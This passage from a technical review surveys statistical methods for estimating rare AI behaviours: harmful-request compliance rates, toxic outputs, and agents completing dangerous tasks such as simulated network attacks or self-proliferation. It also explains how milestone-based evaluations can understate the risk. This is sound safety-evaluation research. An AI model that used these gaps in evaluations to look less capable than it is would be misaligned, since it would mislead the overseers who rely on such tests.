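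Eshra and colleagues used the same procedure to produce estimates for commercial language models, with answer length as the score. They began with 1,000 artificial prompts. At each level, they kept the 100 prompts that drew the longest answers and generated 900 new ones from them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000. After 3,700 evaluations, the estimated probability of an answer that long was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, or 11.5 bits. The same number of plain samples would contain about one success on average.

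The saving is modest because the event is only moderately rare. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling in four cases and the results agreed, but they make no claim about its accuracy at much smaller probabilities. Length is also an unusually convenient score, because an 8,000-token answer is plainly closer to 20,000 tokens than an 800-token answer is.

### Guiding partial text

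To apply splitting while a model is writing, the evaluator has to judge unfinished answers. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a function, called a twist, to do this. For a pass/fail event, the twist should estimate the probability that the model will complete a partial text successfully.

The method keeps a population of partial texts and extends each one token at a time. If the model itself chooses the tokens, each text's weight at each step is its new twist value divided by its old one. A text whose estimated chance of success rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500 gets a weight of 2, so on average it will have twice as many copies as a text whose estimate stays the same. Texts with low weights tend to disappear.

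The final step uses the actual result instead of the twist's prediction. In the product of the weights along a text, each intermediate prediction appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. Multiplying the average weights of all the steps therefore gives an unbiased estimate of p, however bad the twist is. A bad twist still makes the estimate less reliable, for the same reasons that a bad intermediate score does.

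Even when the estimate of p is unbiased, the reported number of bits is too high on average. This is because the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log₂ of the estimates is at most log₂ p. Zhao and colleagues use this bound to check accuracy. They show that an exact sample from the successful texts gives the opposite bound, and a small gap between the two indicates that the method is working. For a very rare event, however, such a sample may be as hard to obtain as the estimate.

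Yang and colleagues add that training the twist on a pass/fail event requires examples of success. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text.

### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that chemists have used since 1996 to simulate proteins, and it doesn't require training a guide. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the evaluator sorts the partial answers into groups, then copies answers in small groups and removes some from large ones until every group has about the same number. The total weight of each group stays the same.

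For example, suppose there are 100 partial stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and only two look likely to turn toxic. After the change, 50 stories descend from those two and share their combined weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The other 50 share the remaining 0.98. If five of the first 50 turn toxic and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

The copying preserves each group's weight both on average and in total, so the estimate is unbiased for any grouping. The grouping affects only the variance, which is smallest when the members of each group have similar chances of eventual success, and grouping them at random wastes most of the effort.

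A toxicity classifier is a poor guide early in a story, because the first few words of a toxic story are usually harmless. Liu and colleagues therefore group early partial answers that produce similar internal activations in the model, and later switch to the classifier's score.

They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. Given an opening about a girl who finds an old cabinet, the model had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, or 16.3 bits, of writing a toxic story. They used 14,336 samples for each estimate and repeated it with 40 random seeds. A gain of 2 in the table means that plain sampling would need twice as many samples for the same accuracy.

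| How the partial stories were grouped | Average estimate | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| By the latest token's representation in layer 3, then by score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| By representations from layer 3 and the final layer, then by score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
| By the average representation in layer 4, then by score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

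The best grouping did about twice as well as plain sampling, while the obvious choice, the toxicity score, did worse. Even with the best grouping, a single estimate was very rough, with a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability. Liu and colleagues also tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' steering method with the same number of samples. They don't report gains for these, but the same calculation from the reported spreads gives about 0.5 and 0.6, so both were less accurate than plain sampling on this task.

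The reference probability is uncertain too. It comes from about a million ordinary samples, which at this rate would contain only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%. Differences of a few per cent between the averages in the table and the reference therefore mean little.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Three of the results for Llama show where the method helps. The table gives the spread of the weighted-ensemble estimates over five seeds, as a share of the reference probability, and the error that plain sampling would have with the same number of samples, 1,024.

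| Type of request | Reference probability | Weighted ensemble's average estimate | Weighted ensemble's spread | Plain sampling's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 20% | 16% |
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 20% | 19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 27% | 62% |

There was no advantage over plain sampling for the two more common events. For the rarest, the spread was less than half as large, though five seeds are too few to measure it well. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo produced no successes for that request.

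Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. All the text comes from the original model, so an evaluator can rescore old samples under a new definition and still get an unbiased estimate. Liu and colleagues tested this on another story opening, lowering the toxicity threshold until the event was about seven times as common. Their estimates based on internal representations stayed within about 2% of the reference. Estimates from the two methods with proposals built for the original event were about 60% too low, because those proposals seldom produced the milder stories that now counted.

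### Splitting an agent's run

Copying a partial text takes little compute because several continuations can share the computations that the model has already stored for it, as *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes. Copying an agent's run also requires restoring its files, software and any other systems it has used.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents that fix bugs in real software. They started each task in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs, and repeated the agent's recorded commands one by one. After each command, they checked that the output and changed files matched the original run. They saved the container every five steps at first and every ten later, so that new runs could start from those saved points.

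The replay matched for 70 of 94 runs, or 74%. The others printed values that changed each time. Dropping such runs during splitting could bias the estimate if they were more or less likely than others to succeed. An evaluator could avoid most replay by saving the state during the original run, but a saved container image keeps only files. The evaluator would also need to save the memory of any program still running, and couldn't return an outside website or a person in the conversation to an earlier moment.

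Each copy should also have only the budget that the original had left. Shen and colleagues did this, and 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. When they gave ten runs the full budget again, the step where the chance of success fell most stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of the ten. Some continuations ran out of memory and crashed, and they replaced these with new ones. They note that on the task most affected, where a natural but wrong fix creates an endless loop, replacing crashed continuations can only raise the estimated chance of success.

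The ideal score for splitting is the probability that the agent will succeed from its current step, which is what they measured. Measuring it took an average of 331 continuations per run, on tasks that the main agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. On a task that the agent solves once in a million attempts, 331 continuations from an early step would almost certainly all fail, so the evaluator would need a score that takes less computation to estimate.

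A language model that reads the transcript is an obvious candidate for scoring unfinished runs, but the study gives reason for caution. Four such models marked the step where they judged each failed run to have first gone wrong. At 107 of the 162 marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. The largest fall often came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis while doing something unremarkable, such as reading a file. The models might do better at ranking unfinished runs, which is a different task from finding a mistake, but Shen and colleagues didn't test that.

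In 17 of the 47 failed runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the chance fell over several steps. Splitting needs intermediate stages, which would exist if successes on hard tasks build up in a similarly gradual way, but there would be almost no stages if those successes depend on one sudden insight.

Evaluators can also divide a task into hand-written subtasks and start the agent at each one from a state they have prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that such tests don't check whether the agent would do equally well from the states it reaches by itself. Splitting doesn't need to assume that it would, because every copy starts from a state that a baseline run reached.

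## Milestones and expert help in dangerous-capability evaluations

In 2024, Google DeepMind used hand-written subtasks to estimate how likely its models were to complete dangerous tasks. The tasks covered areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, in which an agent acquires money or computing resources for itself. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and tests two of its methods on harmless tasks whose success rates could be measured with full runs.

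DeepMind's evaluators began with full runs and tried each later method only when the earlier ones gave no estimate:

1. They ran the agent on the whole task several times and recorded how often it succeeded.
2. If it never did, they divided the task into milestones, which they assumed the agent had to pass in a fixed order. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had passed the earlier ones, then multiplied the success rates together, as in splitting.
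3. If the agent never passed some milestone, they brought in an expert. Each time the agent had to act, they sampled N possible actions and sorted them from most to least probable under the model. The expert took the first action that seemed likely to make progress. This method is called expert best-of-N.
4. If that failed too, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular human-written solution.

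The calculation for the human-written solution multiplies the model's probabilities for every token the agent would have to write, including its reasoning, given the text and tool outputs before it. This is the KL bound with one text representing all the successes, so the product is a lower bound on p, usually a very loose one.

Full runs are now enough to evaluate models on some tasks that no model could previously complete. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed another simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 60% success rate would pass each one 98.4% of the time. Under the same assumptions, an agent that passed each step 80% of the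 time would complete the attack only about once in 1,260 attempts. Milestones are meant for agents like this, which would almost certainly fail all ten full runs.

### How milestones reduce the error

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in 20, so it completes the task about once in 400 attempts. A hundred full runs have a 78% chance of containing no successes, and only about five of them get as far as attempting the second milestone. With roughly the same total resources, an evaluator can instead make 100 attempts at each milestone. The chance that the agent fails every attempt at one of them is about 1%. When the researchers simulated this example, the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times smaller than that of the full-run estimate, which reduces the relative error from about 200% to 65%.

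Højmark and colleagues also prove that dividing a task into milestones never increases the variance if the milestones are independent and each gets as many attempts as the whole task would have had. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds exactly.

The researchers chose ten short tasks, such as following a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. The agents used GPT-4o or, on some of the easier tasks, GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone continued a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one, and the agent got only as many messages as that run had left.

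The full runs were graded in two ways. When a run had to submit the correct result for every milestone in the correct order, the milestone estimates fitted well, and the measured success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all seven. On the folder puzzles, for example, the milestone method estimated a 39% success rate, but the agent succeeded 79% of the time.

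The single exception under the strict grading may be due to chance. The milestone estimate of the success rate for that task was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, while the agent succeeded in one of 100 full runs (1%). An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about 10% of the time.

### Successes that milestones leave out

Multiplying the milestone rates gives the probability of succeeding by the route the evaluator planned. The true p also includes every other route, so the product can only underestimate it. This error makes the AI look less dangerous than it is, and running more attempts doesn't reduce it.

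An agent may complete the steps in a different order. In one of DeepMind's tasks, building a web product, the agent had to sign up for an online service before installing a piece of software, although it could have done either first. Similarly, if an agent always fixes all five independent bugs in a program but in a random order, only one run in 120 follows any particular order. Requiring that order would give 6.9 bits for a task the agent never fails.

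An agent can also skip a step. One milestone in the experiment had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing it. Sometimes the agent used a method nobody had planned for, such as calculating in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. In other runs it solved a milestone but did not submit the result, or guessed the output of a program without running it.

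Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited milestones because each step depended on the one before. They expect larger errors on realistic tasks, where there are more ways to succeed. The method should still work for tasks with only one sensible order of steps. In another of DeepMind's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address.

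### Starting from a prepared state

Even when every milestone is necessary, the estimate depends on the state in which the agent starts each one. In the task with the 0.1% estimate, the agent had to edit a program, run it and edit it again. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality work, and the agent almost never passed the second milestone from there. When the researchers replaced that work with a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, a change of around five bits.

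A prepared state can bias the estimate in either direction. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one model completes programming tasks that another has partly finished. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 solved 54.6% of the tasks alone and 65.6% when it continued the work of Opus 4.7, a stronger Anthropic model. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% alone and 69.2% when it continued Haiku's work. By analogy, a good human-written solution probably helped DeepMind's 2024 models, which would make the estimate of p too high and therefore cautious. But an agent more capable than the person who wrote the solution might do worse from that state than from its own, which would make the estimate too low.

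How much of the earlier work the agent sees also affects its performance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7% of the tasks alone, 67.5% when given the full transcript of a weaker model's run, and 79.7% when given just the edited files. Whether an evaluator includes a transcript of the earlier steps when preparing a milestone can therefore change the result.

Flawed work that looks complete can be an even greater handicap. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents repositories in which another agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. The agents received the original request but no warning. On the DeepSWE benchmark, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from a clean repository, a difference of 0.7 to 2.2 bits. The typical repository already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Every agent inspected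 the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again, and most failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing.

In a full run, an agent may have to build on similar mistakes of its own, which a correct prepared solution removes. The numbers don't apply directly to milestones, because Li and colleagues selected finished work known to be wrong, while an agent at a milestone is partway through a task.

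An agent's transcript can also affect its later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models performing long series of simple steps did better when researchers removed older turns, including any mistakes in them, from the models' context. A clean prepared state would give an agent the same advantage. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that past errors stop having this effect when models reason before they answer, so this source of bias may be small for current agents.

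### Why expert bits are not success rates

Expert best-of-N converts the expert's choices into bits. If the expert takes the i-th action on the sorted list, the method charges

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

It adds up the charges over the run and converts the total back into a probability:

p ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(i_k(i_k + 1))

where k is the number of choices. The charge is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the method assigns to position i. That probability is 1/(i(i + 1)), which falls as i grows and adds up to one over all positions. The first action on the list costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 bits and the tenth 6.8 bits.

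The method fails because it counts at least one bit for the first action, however easy the step is. Højmark and colleagues explain this as a mistake in importance sampling. The expert's choices form a proposal distribution, so each choice should receive its importance weight. If almost any action would make progress, that weight should be close to 1, but the method never assigns more than 1/2.

The penalty is more reasonable for hard steps. Suppose the list is long and in random order, and one action in ten makes progress. The correct factor for the step is 0.1, and the method's factor averages 0.083. If every action makes progress, the correct factor is 1, but the method gives 0.5. A run with 30 such steps would therefore get an estimate of about one in a billion, even if the agent never fails.

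No formula can convert the total into a success rate afterwards. Suppose an easy task totals 5 bits and a hard one totals 25. Adding 20 trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total to 25 bits but hardly changes its success rate. The two tasks then have the same total but very different success rates.

In the experiment, an expert chose from 16 actions at each step, and the researchers averaged three runs per task. One task, with eight milestones, asked the agent to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but expert best-of-N estimated its success rate at 0.4%, or 8 bits, which is the number the method assigns to taking the first action eight times. The estimate for the hardest task was higher, at 0.8%, although the agent succeeded only 3% of the time.

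### The expert completion ratio

The same team proposed a replacement called the expert completion ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the sampled actions make progress, then continues from the best one. The estimated probability of passing every step is the product of these fractions, so an easy step now barely lowers it. If eight of ten actions make progress at one step and five of ten at the next, the estimated probability of passing both is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

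The table compares the three methods with the success rate in full runs, where only the final answer counted.

| Task | Full runs | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, run and edit a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Debug a script | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
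| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Puzzles in folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales table | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

The expert completion ratio was far more accurate than expert best-of-N, coming within two bits of the measured rate on every task, but it was too low on eight of the ten. None of the tasks had a success rate below 3%, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform when the success rate is one in a million.

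Its assumptions are also doubtful at very low probabilities. The method treats every action the expert rejects as a certain failure, although agents often recover from mistakes. If an expert wrongly rejected one good action in ten at each of 30 steps, the estimate would be 4.6 bits too high. Continuing from the best action makes the estimate too low, because the other actions that made progress may lead to harder positions. And if a step needs an action the model produces once in 1,000 samples, ten samples will miss it 99% of the time.

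The team concluded that, of these methods, only full runs were reliable enough for critical decisions. Højmark and colleagues recommended adapting rare-event methods such as weighted ensembles, which Liu and colleagues have since done for text.

### What forty failures prove about a campaign

Milestone tests can also produce no successes. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every one of the four milestones in DeepMind's "Implement paper" task. DeepMind reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the probability that one complete trial would succeed, which corresponds to more than 11 bits.

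DeepMind used a Bayesian calculation that started by treating all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. The estimate therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. Before anyone runs the agent, the expected success rate for the whole task is 1/16 with four milestones and 1/1,024 with ten.

In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed one model's forty failures without such a prior. They found the most dangerous combination of milestone success rates that would still produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. For a single pass through the task, that combination is a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. The agent has to pass all four, so the upper bound on p is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600 (14 bits). Forty failed full runs would give an upper bound of only 8.8% (3.5 bits).

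The risk from a campaign of many attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails. An agent that triggers an alarm may have to start again from nothing, while one that has stolen a password may keep it through any number of later failures. Suppose there are k milestones, each with a small success probability q, and the agent makes B attempts in total, where each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. For large B, as long as completion remains unlikely, the probability of completing the task is approximately

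B · qᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(Bq)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

In B attempts, an agent that loses all its progress whenever it fails needs k successes in a row, and such a run could begin at about B points. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes in total.

If every failure resets all progress, the forty failures imply, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completion is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts. A simple formula gives 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports this 1% limit for only ten attempts. With a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, such an agent would almost certainly complete the task within 185 attempts.

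The next table shows how the certified number of attempts changes with the test. The full-reset figures come from the simple formula.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Maximum risk | Attempts certified, full reset | Attempts certified, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

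Doubling the number of failures multiplies the number of attempts covered by about 14 under full reset, but by less than two if the agent keeps its progress. The full-reset figures in the table also depend strongly on the number of milestones. Sixty failures over six milestones seem to cover more than 1,000 times as many attempts as forty over four, so an evaluator could make a record look much stronger by dividing the task more finely.

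Many real tasks lie between these extremes, because an agent can save its work at some points and return to them. In *AgentRewind* (2026), agents with a system for recovering from failed checks completed more tasks than agents that restarted from the beginning or continued from where they were. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this with checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress since the last one. With four milestones and a checkpoint after the second, the number of failures an evaluator needs grows roughly with the square root of the campaign's length. It grows with the fourth root under full reset, and in direct proportion if the agent keeps all its progress. To limit the risk over a million attempts to one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million if the agent keeps all its progress.

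The checkpoints also determine which milestones to test. In a long campaign, the agent will almost certainly get through a short stretch between checkpoints, so test failures there provide little reassurance. The evaluator should divide nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent is still unlikely to complete.

All these certificates depend on the assumption that, at each milestone, the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The tests don't check this assumption. An agent that learns from its failures would violate it, as would one that does better from its own work than from the prepared state. The certificates also depend on the assumption that there is no other route to the goal.

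A shared cause can violate the assumption even if the agent never learns. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent adopts a plan that gets it through every milestone, and in the rest it always fails. An evaluator who starts afresh at each of the four milestones would measure a 5% success rate at each. Multiplying these rates gives one in 160,000, or 17.3 bits, when the true probability is one in 20, or 4.3 bits. Such an agent would still fail all forty tests about 13% of the time. If causes like this are possible, forty failures spread over four milestones are no stronger evidence than forty failed full runs. The evaluator can't rule out such causes from a record with no successes, because checking whether one success makes the next more likely requires at least one success.

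## Estimating from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling and splitting return an estimate of zero unless they produce at least one success, and for some events nobody can produce one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that converts any text to a string of 256 bits, and finding a text with a given hash would take an infeasible amount of computation. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that we can treat the output as 256 fair coin flips. Any particular hash therefore has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 256 bits.

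This estimate relies on an assumption about the function and may be correct only on average. Suppose the model picks its input from a list of a billion texts, each equally likely. At most a billion hashes can then occur, each with a probability of at least one in a billion, and every other hash has a probability of zero. The average probability over all possible hashes is exactly 2⁻²⁵⁶, but no single hash has that probability.

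Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how likely a language model is to produce a rare output, even without an example of that output. In their method, activation extrapolation, the evaluator runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output.

### Recombining parts of activations

Their main method of this kind is quadratic logit decomposition. It uses the last vector of activations before the model calculates its logits. In their small models this vector has 512 numbers, and it completely determines which token the model outputs. To estimate the probability of a target token, the evaluator takes these steps:

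1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the vector for each one. Wu and Hilton used 65,536 prompts.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target. If the vectors followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest way to get the target.
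4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine the first part of every vector with the remainder of every vector, which gives n² synthetic vectors.
6. Count the share of synthetic vectors that would make the model output the target.

The 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion combinations, but a program doesn't have to check each one. For any given remainder, the first parts that produce the target all lie in a single interval, so once the program has sorted the first parts, it can quickly count how many fall inside. The same 65,536 model runs can be reused for every target token.

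Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large. Each part is that large for one prompt in 1,000, independently of the other, so the true probability is one in a million. Among 10,000 prompts, about ten have a large first part and about ten have a large remainder, but there is only a 1% chance that any prompt has both. Recombining the parts gives about 100 successes among 100 million synthetic vectors, which matches the true probability. With n prompts, the smallest probability the method can detect is therefore about 1/n², compared with 1/n for plain sampling. Because the 100 successes come from only about 20 prompts, the relative error is about 46%, compared with 10% for 100 independent successes.

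The gain is largest when both parts contribute equally. Wu and Hilton work out the case where the parts are independent normal values and the target appears when their weighted sum is large enough. For a one-in-a-billion event, the method needs roughly 30,000 samples if the weights are equal and 100,000 if one is twice the other. If only one part matters, the method needs a billion samples, the same as plain sampling.

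Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, but the calculation requires them to be independent, which is a stronger condition. Correlation is an average over all prompts, so it can be zero even if the largest values of the two parts always occur together. In the example above, the true probability would then be one in 1,000, but the method would still estimate one in a million, 10 bits too many. If the largest values never occurred together, the true probability would be zero.

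Wu and Hilton found that this assumption limits the method in practice. With many more than 65,536 samples, the method's accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of importance sampling. An unequal split between the parts can't explain this, because the error it causes should disappear with enough samples.

Wu and Hilton also tried a simpler baseline, the Gaussian logit difference. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit. The difference reaches zero when the model outputs the target. The evaluator treats this difference as normally distributed and uses its mean and standard deviation to estimate how often it reaches zero. In their tests, they used a variant of this formula with constants fitted to tokens of known probability.

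On the benchmark also used for importance sampling, the Gaussian baseline had a typical error of 3.5 to 3.6 bits, barely better than the 3.7 to 3.8 bits from assigning every target the same probability. Quadratic logit decomposition had an error of 2.8 bits on the one-layer model and 3.2 bits on the two larger ones. The better of the two importance samplers had an error of 2.1 to 2.6 bits.

### Splitting in activation space

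Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), replaces the recombination step with adaptive multilevel splitting, applied to activation vectors instead of texts. A vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event happens when the score reaches zero.

Splitting needs a baseline distribution to draw from, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a language model's activations. Parulekar and Liu therefore whiten 65,536 recorded vectors and assume that each coordinate independently follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This distribution, which they call the prior, is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. A coordinate exceeds 6 about once in 1,100 draws under the prior, compared with about once in a billion under a standard normal distribution.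 They chose heavy tails because language models' activations contain extreme values.

The method starts with 2,000 of the recorded vectors. At each level it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them to bring the total back to 2,000, and moves each copy up to 900 times at random. The gradient of the prior steers these moves towards typical activations, and the method rejects any move that takes the score below the current threshold. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. The method doesn't need to find a text that produces the target.

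Parulekar and Liu tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and prompts under several scoring rules. In the table, the balanced loss penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high, while the cautious loss penalises underestimates more. Lower values are better for both losses, which are on different scales.

| Layers in the model | Balanced loss, quadratic | Balanced loss, splitting | Cautious loss, quadratic | Cautious loss, splitting |
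|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Under the balanced loss, splitting did better than quadratic decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods were nearly tied on the two-layer model. Under the cautious loss, quadratic decomposition did better on all three. Quadratic decomposition tends to overestimate p, especially for the rarest events, while splitting's estimates are generally closer to the truth but include some severe underestimates. The cautious loss penalizes an estimate 1,000 times too low about 170 times as much as one 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates can dominate the average. On the two-layer model, prompts made of hexadecimal digits account for 93% of splitting's total loss.

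These results favour quadratic decomposition, because underestimating p does more harm than overestimating it. But the method is not guaranteed to overestimate p. Its bias depends on how the activations depart from independence, so it could underestimate p for another model or event.

The balanced ranking also depends on how rare the event is. For probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, splitting had the lower loss on every model. Above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, quadratic decomposition was better on the two larger models. It is also much faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with nearly seven minutes for splitting.

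In these tests, quadratic decomposition also beat both importance samplers on average, reversing Wu and Hilton's result. This may be partly because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the published code for quadratic decomposition, which made the method more accurate. They also scored raw estimates, without Wu and Hilton's correction, which heavily penalized the importance samplers each time they found no successes.

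### Errors that more samples do not remove

An activation-based estimate contains two kinds of error. Sampling error shrinks with more samples, but the error from assuming a distribution of activations that differs from the real one stays the same.

To separate the variation between runs from the rest of the error, Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on the same targets. Repeated splitting runs for one target typically differed by a third of a bit or less. Across targets, the errors had a standard deviation of 2 to 10 bits, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance. An evaluator who gets nearly the same estimate every time therefore learns very little about its accuracy.

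They also checked whether the severe underestimates came from copies that stayed too close to their parents. The scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values after about a dozen moves, far fewer than the 900 allowed, so this was probably not the cause.

Changing the prior had a much larger effect. For hexadecimal prompts on the two-layer model, a normal prior gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 targets. With a t distribution, this happened for six targets at ten degrees of freedom, one at five and none at three. A prior in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together also eliminated the failure seen at five degrees of freedom, though that is a difference of only one target. The thickness of the tails mattered much less for two other kinds of prompt.

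Parulekar and Liu could see which priors failed because they knew the true probabilities. They had tuned their own choice of prior on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and an evaluator could do the same. But a prior that fits at one in 10,000 may not fit at one in a billion. The sampler can also reach activations that no text would produce, and it then counts successes that could never happen.

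### The presumption of independence

Wu and Hilton did their study at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation whose research programme aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a network's structure. The programme starts from the presumption of independence, which means that researchers treat two quantities as unrelated unless they know a reason why they are related, and revise the estimate when somebody finds one.

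The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates what this could achieve. Suppose a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, or about 60 bits. An evaluator could estimate this by measuring each condition separately with a few million samples, whereas observing all three at once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the same rare inputs satisfied all three conditions, the probability would be one in a million, or about 20 bits. The evaluator therefore has to know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent.

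ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Sampling relies on this assumption. If a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, someone using sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate would need to find a reason in the network's weights before extending the pattern to other inputs.

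ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a short explanation of the particular network, achieves a squared error no higher than that of n random samples in about the same computing time. This is a low standard for rare events, because an estimate of zero already meets it when an event's probability is well below 1/n. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

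So far, ARC's strongest results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its method, cumulant propagation, estimates a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from a normal distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's means, covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from normality.

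For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can provably reach a given, sufficiently small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the number of units in a layer. In experiments with 256 units per layer and equal computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

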